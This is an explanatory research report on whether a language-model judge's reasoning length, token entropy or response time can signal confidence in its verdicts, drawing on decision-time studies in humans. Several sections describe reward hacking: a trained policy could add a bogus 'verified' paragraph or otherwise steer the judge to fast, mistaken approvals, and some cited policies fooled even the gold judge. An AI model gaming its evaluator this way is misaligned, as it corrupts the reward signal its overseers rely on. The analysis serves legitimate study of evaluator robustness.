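# Using an evaluator's deliberation effort as a confidence signal, and what policies trained on it learn

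## Evaluators, policies and the three measures of effort

Developers of language models often use one model to grade another's work. The grader, or judge, reads an answer, usually writes out some reasoning, and then approves or rejects the answer. Suppose a judge approves one answer after 200 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) and another after 1,200. A designer who turns these verdicts into training rewards may trust the first more, assuming that a judge takes longer over cases it is likely to get wrong. The work a judge does before its verdict is its deliberation effort, and a confidence estimate computed from that effort is an effort signal.

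Designers want a confidence signal because judges make mistakes without reliably signalling them. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model judges as systematically overconfident and observes that current practice treats all their verdicts as equally reliable. Deliberation effort is available with every verdict without extra work. When a judge deliberates heavily before approving an answer, a system could reduce the reward, discard the verdict, or call in a stronger judge. Each choice creates a different incentive for the model being trained.

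### How a verdict trains a policy

The policy is the model being trained. When a program can check the policy's answers, by running code or matching a number, training needs no judge. Essays, advice and much open-ended reasoning can't be checked this way, so a model has to judge them. A reward model reads the output and returns a score directly, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first, which takes far more computation but can be more accurate. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers when style favors the worse one. A leading reward model chose correctly in 46.6% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, chose correctly in 78.9%. A reward model also leaves no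 written reasoning, so most effort signals need a reasoning judge.

A common way to turn scores into training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then computes each output's advantage, which is how far its reward r lies above or below the average of its group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

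A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Take a group of four. The judge approves outputs A and B and rejects C and D, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. Training makes the outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) puts the rule. Now let A be the answer that took the judge 200 tokens and B the one that took 1,200, and let the designer credit the slow approval with 0.6 instead of 1:

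| Output | Verdict | Judge's reasoning | Plain reward | Advantage | Discounted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | 200 tokens | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.41 |
| B | approve | 1,200 tokens | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.47 |
| C | reject | 400 tokens | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.94 |
| D | reject | 600 tokens | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.94 |

The discount leaves B above average, but training now reinforces A three times as strongly. The effect is larger when the judge approves all four outputs. With plain rewards, all four then score the same, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. With the discount, their rewards differ only according to the judge's effort.

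Rewards can take values between pass and fail. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges give a mark from 0 to 9 and used a soft score as the reward. This is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each: Σ x·p(x). If a judge puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 7, it prints "8", but the reward is 7.6.

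This calculation does not depend on whether an answer is right. If B is wrong, the judge's approval is a false acceptance, but B's advantage is still positive. According to *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a false rejection discards a useful example, while a false acceptance rewards flawed reasoning, which repeated rounds of training can amplify.

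Counting false acceptances requires gold labels, which are verdicts from a source that the experimenter trusts and keeps out of the policy's reward. Human experts can supply them, but Liu and colleagues used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It provided the examples from which their smaller judges learned to grade, and later graded the finished policies on 1,000 prompts that the policies had not trained on. These gold labels can be wrong, since some of the policies learned to write outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b too.

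### Trace length, token entropy and time

Trace length, the number of tokens in the written reasoning, is the easiest measure to collect. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, stress that it requires only the trace, with no change to the prompt and no access to the model's probabilities. Some models return the trace in a separate field of their response. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reads a judge's reasoning from that field and uses a "reasoning effort" parameter to set how deeply the judge reasons.

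That parameter can cause confusion because effort has opposite meanings across judges and within one. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter judge to reason briefly, moderately or at length. Their traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and agreement with the gold judge rose with length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The effort signal instead compares how many tokens one judge, at one setting, uses on different answers. A judge that generally reasons longer can be more reliable overall and still be least reliable on the answers that take it longest. Malformed outputs can also make a raw token count misleading. Before their final round of training, 5–10% of these reasoning judges' outputs were malformed. Some repeated tokens without ever stopping, which produces a very long trace without much deliberation.

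Token entropy describes how spread out a model's probabilities are at the moment it picks its next token. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first candidate token, p₂ to the second and so on, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

If a judge about to write its verdict puts all its probability on "correct", the entropy is H = −1 × log 1 = 0. If it splits its probability evenly between "correct" and "incorrect", H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Computing H requires the model's token probabilities, which not every provider exposes. H also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

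A trace has an entropy at every position, so a designer has to decide which positions to count. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B produced while solving competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the entropy of the even split above. The high values fell on words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction, and the low values fell on word endings and fragments of formulas. These tokens came from a solver, not a judge, but if judging looks similar, an average over the whole trace mixes the entropy of a few real decisions with many values near zero.

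Wei and colleagues average confidence over the whole output. They convert the entropy H at each position to a confidence, c = 1 − H / log |V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Confidence is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. No working judge comes near 0. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge that splits its probability equally between "correct" and "incorrect" still has a confidence of 0.94 at that position.

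Time is the only one of the three measures that also works for human judges, for whom an experimenter records the delay before the response. With models it is the crudest measure, because it includes network delays, server load and limits on how many requests a provider accepts per minute. It can still reflect difficulty. Xu and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 the 719 answer pairs on which their reward model was least certain, and the evaluation took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for 719 randomly chosen pairs. They read the gap as a sign that the uncertain pairs were harder. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on pairs that a different model was uncertain about, so the two models seem to have found some of the same cases difficult.

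### Ranking errors and being calibrated

The usual test of a confidence signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose shorter traces count as more confident, and a judge gives three correct verdicts after 200, 300 and 700 tokens and two wrong ones after 500 and 1,200. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong verdict, the correct one has the shorter trace in all but one (700 against 500), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

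A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 80% confidence. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it. Devic and colleagues show that a model can be well calibrated and still rank its answers poorly. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

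Devic and colleagues also found this split in practice when they compared a reasoning model's stated confidence with that of the ordinary model it was built from on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The reasoning model's confidence ranked its errors better (0.789 against 0.730) but was worse calibrated (an error of 0.141 against 0.042).

Which property a designer needs depends on the use. Sending the least certain tenth of verdicts to a person requires only a good ranking. Multiplying a reward by a confidence requires a calibrated probability, so the designer must first use gold labels to estimate how often verdicts with traces of a given length, such as 1,200 tokens, are correct. An AUROC over all verdicts mixes approvals with rejections, so a signal could score well mainly by spotting mistaken rejections. The errors that training reinforces are false acceptances, so the AUROC for approvals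 alone matters most for that use.

### Ordinary outputs and selected ones

We need evidence on whether effort predicts a judge's errors on ordinary outputs, which nobody has selected for their scores, and whether it still does so on outputs that training has favored because they scored well.

An AUROC describes a judge together with a particular collection of outputs, and training changes the collection. Suppose a judge approves 200 answers, 100 quickly and 100 slowly. Of the quick approvals, 95 are right and 5 wrong; of the slow ones, 70 are right and 30 wrong. Quickness then predicts correctness with an AUROC of about 0.72. Suppose also that the five answers wrongly approved quickly all end with a paragraph claiming to have verified the result, and that the judge tends to stop reasoning when it reaches such a paragraph. Training rewards that paragraph wherever it appears. If the policy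 learns to add it to every answer, all 200 approvals are quick, 35 of them are still wrong, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the policy adds it only to the answers it cannot get right, all 35 wrong answers are approved quickly while 70 correct ones are still approved slowly, and the AUROC drops to 0.29. Quick approvals are then more likely to be wrong than slow ones, although the judge itself has not changed.

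The example does not show that this must happen. Perhaps the only dependable way to get quick approval is to be correct and clear. Training on the signal would then improve the policy and leave the signal intact. The outcome depends on whether there is an easier way to get quick approval and whether training finds it. Measurements on ordinary outputs cannot settle that, because a rare trick barely changes the average.

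Judges' scores, as opposed to their effort, have already failed in this way. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of outputs almost as well as the best 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 89.3). But most policies trained on judges that did not reason reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge first rose and then fell. *DeepSeekMath* had anticipated a milder version of the problem, noting that an old reward model may no longer suffice as the policy changes, and experimented with retraining the reward model along the way.

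Effort might hold up better than scores if a judge works harder on outputs because they are strange. The confidence signal would then fall, as it should, when a policy drifts toward such outputs. Xu and colleagues found something similar in their reward model, which was consistently more uncertain on unfamiliar data and less accurate where its uncertainty was high. But they computed that uncertainty with a method designed to register distance from the training data, and effort is not designed to do that. They also measured it on fixed benchmarks, where no policy had been trained to make the answers look certain.

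## Human judges: decision time, confidence and its strategic use

Since at least 1911, psychologists have compared how long people take to make a judgment with how accurate it is. A mathematical model now predicts both how often people are right and how long they take. It explains why hard decisions tend to be slow, but it also includes a case in which a person decides quickly and is almost always wrong.

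### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two verdicts gathers evidence a little at a time. The evidence is noisy, so the running total wanders as it builds up. At time t the total is

E(t) = vt + B(t)

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and B(t) is random noise (standard Brownian motion). The person decides when the total first reaches +a, which produces one verdict, or −a, which produces the other. If +a stands for the correct verdict, v measures how strongly the evidence, as this person takes it in, favors that verdict. The boundary a measures the person's caution, because a higher boundary requires more evidence for a decision.

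Two formulas, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out, give the chance of ending at the upper boundary and the average time to reach either one:

P(upper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

E[T] = (a / v) · tanh(av)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the person is guessing and takes a² on average. Measured response times also include the time needed to read the options and press a button, which researchers call non-decision time and try to subtract. Some values, in arbitrary units of time:

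| Case | Drift v | Boundary a | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Misleading | −2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |
| Hard, cautious person | 0.2 | 2 | 69% | 3.80 |
| Easy, cautious person | 2 | 2 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

The argument for treating effort as a sign of doubt rests entirely on the first two rows. When the evidence is weak, the accumulated evidence takes longer to reach a boundary and is more likely to reach the wrong one.

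In the misleading case, the evidence strongly favors the wrong choice, perhaps because the person has misread the question or the answer under review looks better than it is. Changing the sign of v changes the sign of both a/v and tanh(av), so the average decision time is the same as in the easy case, but the person is wrong 98% of the time.

The last two rows show why times from different people are hard to compare. The cautious person takes as long over an easy case as the less cautious one takes over a hard case. Caution and difficulty both slow people down, but caution makes them more accurate and difficulty makes them less so. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) cites a study of guessing games that found both patterns. Slower players earned more than other players, but each player earned less on their own slower decisions.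 The language-model judges of Liu and colleagues fit the first pattern, while an effort signal relies on the second.

### What a quick verdict reveals

In the basic model, decision time carries no information about correctness once v and a are fixed. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and it follows from a short calculation. Without drift, the total is equally likely to hit +a or −a at any given moment. A drift of v multiplies the probability of every path that ends at E at time t by exp(vE − v²t/2). This factor is exp(av − v²t/2) for paths ending at +a and exp(−av − v²t/2) for paths ending at −a. The ratio of the two is exp(2av), which does not depend on t, so the odds of being right are the same for the fastest verdicts as for the slowest.

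Decision time is informative only because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of a person's cases are easy (v = 2) and half are hard (v = 0.2), with a = 1. A verdict reached at time 0.2 is probably from an easy case and has an 87% chance of being right. A verdict reached at time 2 is almost certainly from a hard case and has a 62% chance of being right.

If half of the easy cases become misleading ones, with v = −2, verdicts at time 0.2 are right only 53% of the time and those at time 2 are right 59% of the time, so slower verdicts are now more accurate than fast ones. In this example, the reversal happens once about 40% of the cases with strong evidence are misleading. It cannot be detected from the decision times alone, because misleading cases have exactly the same distribution of times as easy ones.

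People may depart from the basic model by lowering their standards as time passes, so that the boundary narrows and a late decision rests on less evidence. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) tested this hypothesis in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* by varying the cost of time. If the boundary at time t is b(t), the odds of being right become exp(2v·b(t)). When v is positive, these odds fall as b(t) shrinks, so slow verdicts would be less reliable even among equally hard cases, and time would be a better signal than the basic model implies. On a misleading case, where v is negative, a narrowing boundary would make slow verdicts more accurate.

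### Elapsed time as a cue to certainty

People feel less sure of slow decisions. That could be because they notice how long they spent deciding, or only because slow decisions tend to be hard ones, where the evidence feels weak anyway. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) tried to separate the two explanations in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*.

Six observers watched a cloud of dots and reported whether it was moving up or down. On each trial, between 0% and 51.2% of the dots moved together while the rest jumped about at random. Observers answered when they were ready by moving their eyes to one of two horizontal bars, and where they looked along the bar showed their confidence, from guessing at the left end to certainty at the right. A single eye movement reported both the choice and the confidence, so observers could not keep thinking between the two. They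 then heard a sound indicating whether they were right, so they could learn how speed and accuracy were related.

Response times and accuracy were closely related. The researchers fitted a version of the model with two competing accumulators to each person's response times alone. The fitted model predicted how accuracy would vary with motion strength, with an average R² of 0.62 (1 would be a perfect prediction).

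At every strength of motion, people were less confident when they took longer to respond. Among decisions that took equally long, they were more confident when the motion was stronger, so time was not the only cue. They were also surer of their fast errors than of their slow ones. For five of the six observers, the slope relating confidence to time did not differ significantly between errors and correct answers.

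A correlation could still come from some hidden difference between trials, so Kiani and colleagues changed the decision time directly. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they replayed the previous 160 milliseconds of dots in reverse. This roughly cancelled the evidence the observer had just gathered, so the decision had to continue from an earlier point. None of the five participants reported noticing anything unusual. The reversal added an average of 223 milliseconds to their response times. Their accuracy did not measurably change, but their confidence fell by about as much as the extra time would predict.

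The cancellation was only approximate, because random activity in the brain continues during the reversed clip. Accuracy might therefore have fallen slightly, though the pooled data were enough to detect a drop of 4.5 percentage points. In four of the five people, confidence fell by more than the slight downward trend in accuracy could explain. This is good evidence that elapsed time itself affects confidence in decisions that last up to a few seconds. Kiani and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to longer and more complex decisions, such as grading an essay.

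If it does extend to them, asking human judges how sure they are would not give an independent check on a time-based signal, because their answers would depend partly on how long they took. The experiment also has no counterpart to the misleading case. Apart from the short reversed clips, the dots never moved systematically in the wrong direction, and the errors came from noise.

### Response time in preference learning

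Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers. A single choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Several groups have tried to infer the strength of the preference from response times. In this use of the drift-diffusion model, the drift v is the difference between the values a person places on the two options, and there need not be a correct answer.

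Score a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The average choice is then tanh(av). Dividing it by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves

E[choice] / E[T] = v / a

With a = 1 and v = 2, for instance, the average choice is 0.964, the average time is 0.482 and the ratio is 2. Choices alone are a poor guide to strong preferences because they are almost always the same. A person with v = 2 picks the first option 98.2% of the time and one with v = 3 picks it 99.8% of the time, so it takes many choices to tell them apart. Their average decision times differ more, at 0.48 and 0.33.

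*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* compares the weight of information each comparison contributes with and without decision times. The weight is a²(1 − tanh²(av)) from choices alone, and at least the average decision time when times are added, if all comparisons are equally strong. For a weak preference of v = 0.2, the two weights are 0.96 and 0.99, so timing adds almost nothing. For stronger preferences, they are 0.07 and 0.48 at v = 2, and 0.01 and 0.33 at v = 3. The paper applies this to a system that must find a person's favorite option within a fixed time. In simulations built on three real datasets, the system made fewer mistakes when it used times as well as choices.

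The identity needs an average time for each pair of options, but in practice a labeler may see a pair only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train one model to predict the time and another to predict the reward difference r. The simplest approach would minimize (Y − r·t)², where Y is the choice and t the predicted time, but any error in t would then distort r. They minimize this instead:

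(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

T is the time the person actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference. If the predicted time is too short by an amount d, the last term is too small by r·d, but the middle term makes up r₀·d of it. The remaining error is d·(r − r₀), which is small when the first estimate is reasonable. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in experiments on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including a task with images. They point out a difficulty with text, where the non-decision time may depend on what people have to read. For example, a labeler who spends a minute on two long essays may still have found the choice easy.

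*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. The reward model learns to predict a larger difference in reward for the comparisons that annotators settled faster than others in the same group. A slow but decisive annotator therefore no longer looks undecided. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched choice-only training while using 61–83% of the data. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times. Their test on language data used the level of agreement among annotators instead of response times.

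Echenique and colleagues address the problem that pooled choices can misrepresent the average preference when labelers disagree. Suppose that 60% of labelers mildly prefer answer X (v = 1) and 40% strongly prefer answer Y (v = −3). With a = 1, X wins 53% of the choices, although the average value of v is −0.6, which favors Y. The labelers who prefer Y decide more than twice as fast, in 0.33 units of time against 0.76. The researchers weight each choice by a function of its response time so that the weighted choice equals the labeler's drift on average. They prove that this recovers the average preference even when labelers are anonymous and make only one choice each. The method requires all labelers to share the same boundary, because otherwise a hasty labeler would look like one with a strong preference. It worked on synthetic data and on one real dataset, in which people chose between smaller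 rewards soon and larger ones later. Estimates from choices alone stayed biased even with more data.

The theory is well developed, but most of the measured gains come from simulated response times, and the real data do not come from people comparing a language model's answers. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times. These methods also measure the strength of a preference, whether or not it is well founded. If a misled labeler has v = −2, the identity returns −2, which is ten times as large in magnitude as the estimate for a labeler who leans the right way with v = 0.2. Using response times would therefore give the misled labeler more influence.

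### Bargainers who change their own timing

In all of these methods, the person making the choice has no reason to hide how long it took. Konovalov and Krajbich studied a bargaining game in which the buyer does. The seller names a price for an item, and the buyer, who alone knows what the item is worth to them, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the seller makes one more offer, but any gains from a deal at that stage shrink by a fifth. Suppose the first price is $30. A buyer who values the item at $35 gives up only $5 by rejecting and should find it easy, while one who values it at $50 gives up $20 and should hesitate. A seller who notices the hesitation can hold out for a higher second price, so the buyer has a reason to reject quickly.

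Konovalov and Krajbich worked out how this could affect the signal's value. In a simplified version of the game, buyers' values range from 0 to 100, and buyers can either respond fast or pay a small cost to learn their exact value and respond slowly. Without timing information, the seller expects to earn 22.5. If the seller can see response times and buyers don't adapt, expected earnings rise to 31.25. But buyers can adapt. In the equilibrium the researchers describe, everyone responds fast, buyers whose value is above the price reject 46% of the time, and the seller's earnings return to about 22.5.

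They then ran two laboratory experiments. In the "Live" experiment, 90 people bargained over vouchers for real money. Each person played one block of 20 rounds in which the seller could not see when the buyer decided, and another in which a message appeared on the seller's screen as soon as the buyer decided. The order of the blocks varied between people. Buyers had 11 seconds to decide, and their decision appeared only when that time was up, so a fast answer did not end the round sooner. In the "Explicit-RT" experiment, 66 people first bargained with response times hidden. They then acted as sellers facing rejections recorded earlier, with each response time shown in writing.

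Buyers' speed revealed their values in every condition. They took longer to reject when the item was worth more to them and when the price was lower. Whether anyone acted on this depended on how noticeable the timing was:

| Condition | Sellers asked for more after slow rejections | Buyers favored speed |
|---|---|---|
| Live, first half | No | No |
| Live, second half | Yes | Yes, they decided faster when visible |
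| Explicit-RT | Yes | Yes, they picked fast rejections |

The last entry comes from a separate task. Each participant saw two earlier rejections, with the buyer's value, the first price and the response time for each, and picked the one they expected to have led to the better second offer. They tended to pick faster rejections, which suggests they understood how sellers would react. In the first half of the Live experiment, by contrast, buyers and sellers behaved as if they were unaware of the timing, even when it was visible. Those who saw response times in the second half had already played with hidden times, and the new instructions drew their attention to the change. Konovalov and Krajbich conclude that people know what a delay means but do not always think to look for it.

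Sellers in the Explicit-RT experiment earned 14.1 units after a rejection when they could see buyers' decision times, compared with 11.6 when they could not. In the second half of the Live experiment, sellers also earned more after a rejection when times were visible (13.7 against 10.7), while buyers earned less (18.4 against 21.1), a difference of borderline statistical significance. But when sellers in that half faced recorded rejections from buyers whose times had been hidden, seeing the times made practically no difference to their earnings.

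Buyers tried to hurry when sellers were watching, but their response times still reflected their values, and sellers seem to have relied on the times only slightly less. One reason may be that hurrying makes choices less accurate. In the model, a buyer can speed up by lowering the boundary, a. With v = 2, cutting a from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average time from 0.48 to 0.19, but the share of choices that match the buyer's real interest falls from 98% to 88%. Another reason may be lack of practice, since each person bargained for only 40 rounds.

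### Timing on eBay

Sellers' response times on eBay vary with the size of the offer, even though experienced traders might be better at hiding their hesitation. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) analyzes 1.02 million bargaining exchanges on the site, where a seller has 48 hours to respond to a buyer's offer. Over most of the range of offers, the median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours as offers improved, while the median time to reject rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. To check that the offers caused the delays, the researchers posed as buyers and made 3,586 offers of varying size for trading cards. The estimated effects were nearly identical, although the effect on rejections was not statistically significant in the main analysis of this smaller sample.

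The signal is weaker for individuals than these averages suggest. Among sellers with enough data, 69% accepted better offers faster, but only 53% rejected better offers more slowly. In the regressions, the effect was also less than half as large for rejections as for acceptances. A buyer therefore learns less from the seller's timing after a rejection than after an acceptance, even though only a rejected buyer can still use the information.

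Cotet and colleagues also found very fast "errors", their term for unlikely decisions (rejecting an offer above 75% of the list price or accepting one below 25%). The drift-diffusion model predicts this, because when the drift is strong, the rare decision against it is as fast as the usual one. But some of these decisions may have been sensible, for example when the listing was a gift card or a scam.

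Konovalov and Krajbich take the eBay pattern as a sign that response times stay informative even among experienced sellers. The data show that timing is informative in a real market, but not that it stays informative once people reward or punish it, because eBay buyers do not seem to use the information in the expected way. A slow rejection means that the offer was close to acceptable, and Cotet and colleagues confirmed that sellers who rejected slowly were more likely to accept a second offer. Yet buyers were less likely to make one after a slow rejection. If buyers don't exploit a seller's hesitation, the seller has little to gain by hiding it.

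### Changing someone else's timing

In the bargaining experiments, the person whose decision time is observed is also the person who manipulates it. When a policy trains on an effort signal, these roles are separate. The judge deliberates and may have no stake in how long that takes, while the policy writes the text the judge is evaluating.

This removes some of the obstacles that the buyers faced. A judge who leans weakly toward rejecting a wrong answer, with a drift of 0.2 toward rejection and a boundary of 1, approves it 40% of the time and takes 0.99 units of time on average. If the policy rewrites the answer so that the evidence seems to point toward approval with a drift of 2, the judge approves it 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units. The policy gains both approval and speed, whereas a buyer who hurries loses accuracy. The policy could also make the judge less careful. With the original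 drift, halving the boundary cuts the average time to 0.25 units and raises the approval rate to 45%. The judge makes more mistakes, which benefits a policy whose answer is wrong.

The buyers in the first half of the Live experiment failed to exploit timing because they did not think of it. But training can favor outputs that shorten deliberation even if the policy has no model of what a delay indicates, as long as it sometimes produces such outputs.

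The closest human parallel is the reversed clip in the experiment by Kiani and colleagues. The experimenters altered what the judges saw, which made decisions slower and confidence lower but did not measurably change accuracy. This shows that an outsider can shift confidence separately from accuracy by changing how long a decision takes, without the judges noticing. A policy, however, would gain from faster decisions and higher confidence. The experimenters also designed the clip by hand, so we can't infer from the result how easily training would find something similar.

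## Language models: how well reasoning length and token entropy predict errors

Most of the evidence on effort signals in language models comes from solvers (models that answer exam questions) rather than judges. Researchers give a fixed model, which has not been trained to look confident, questions with known answers and check whether trace length or token entropy separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

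### Trace length and stated confidence

In a study listed by ICML 2026, Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six derive from Qwen2.5, a non-reasoning model, so comparing them with it shows what reasoning training adds. Each model answered about 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which cover trivia, science, medical exams and broad academic exams. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence in three formats: a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, and a list of five guesses with a confidence for each.

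These are the AUROCs for the 32-billion-parameter models, averaged over the datasets and the three prompts:

| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary model) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |

Across the four reasoning models, trace length has an average AUROC of 0.716 and stated confidence 0.718, so the two predict errors about equally well. Devic and colleagues rescaled each signal to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. The sum had the highest AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, so the two signals detect partly different errors. Length was a weaker predictor in the two smaller reasoning models, averaging 0.65,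 but this was still higher than the 0.57 for the model they were derived from.

The average for length also varied less with the wording of the prompt than the average for stated confidence. Across the three prompts, it ranged from 0.706 to 0.722, compared with 0.685 to 0.740 for stated confidence. It hardly changed when the prompt did not mention confidence.

The differences between datasets are larger. Length averaged 0.79 on TriviaQA's trivia questions, but 0.58 on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, fewer than half of which the models answered correctly. In a third dataset, FolkTexts, models predict whether a person's income is above a threshold from a description based on US census data. Two people with the same description may earn different amounts, so no amount of reasoning can settle the question. Under the two prompts that asked for numbers, stated confidence reached 0.72 on FolkTexts,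 while length reached only 0.62. Perhaps models stop early when more reasoning won't help, in which case a short trace could still come with high uncertainty.

### Difficulty, failed attempts and GRPO's length bias

Hard questions take more steps and produce more errors, so length might predict errors only because it reflects difficulty. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 mathematics questions that another language model had sorted by difficulty. Within every difficulty level, OpenThinker2's trace length still predicted its errors better than chance. But a model's difficulty ratings are not exact, and questions at the same level can still differ in difficulty.

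*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter control. Ten reasoning models wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers subtracted each question's average from the length and correctness of its traces, so any remaining correlation had to come from differences between traces for the same question. For most models, shorter traces were correct more often. Among the mathematics problems, this pattern was most consistent at the harder levels. The design resembles GRPO, which also compares a model's attempts at the same question.

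Feng and colleagues also found a better predictor than length. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors in all ten models, on both mathematics and science, while length did not do so consistently. When the researchers removed the abandoned attempts from traces that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. They infer that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows. If so, a long trace with many failed attempts is partly a cause of the error as well as a sign that the problem was hard.

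The link between length and error could also be an artifact of training. The standard GRPO formula divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long, and reinforces right answers most strongly per token when they are short.

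To test this, Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems in two separate runs, one with GRPO and one with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by length. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal can improve without the length bias. But both gains are small, and more than 40% of the larger one came from TriviaQA alone. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with Dr. GRPO.

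These runs do not explain the much stronger signal in the 32-billion-parameter models. All four of those models learned from reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1, one of them from only about 1,000 traces. Skywork-OR1 was later trained with a version of GRPO that lacks the length bias, but it started from R1-Distill, and Devic and colleagues acknowledge that its length pattern may come from that earlier stage. R1's developers trained it with GRPO, so all four models could have acquired the bias by imitating its traces.

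### A strong length signal without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and accuracy. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that length also strongly predicted errors in models without that training. He collected eight answers per problem from eight models, counting two sizes of Qwen3 twice, with reasoning mode on and off. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC of output length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, averaging 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others.

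The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, since they have the same weights as the reasoning versions. The two Gemma-3 models are better evidence because, according to Althoubi, they had no reasoning post-training. The larger one had the highest value of all, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning models would show the stronger link, and reports that the prediction failed.

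He attributes the disagreement to the answer format. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 across three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on two multiple-choice sets. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets are multiple-choice. The length of a derivation tracks the difficulty of the problem when a model has to derive a number, but length may vary little when the model only picks a letter.

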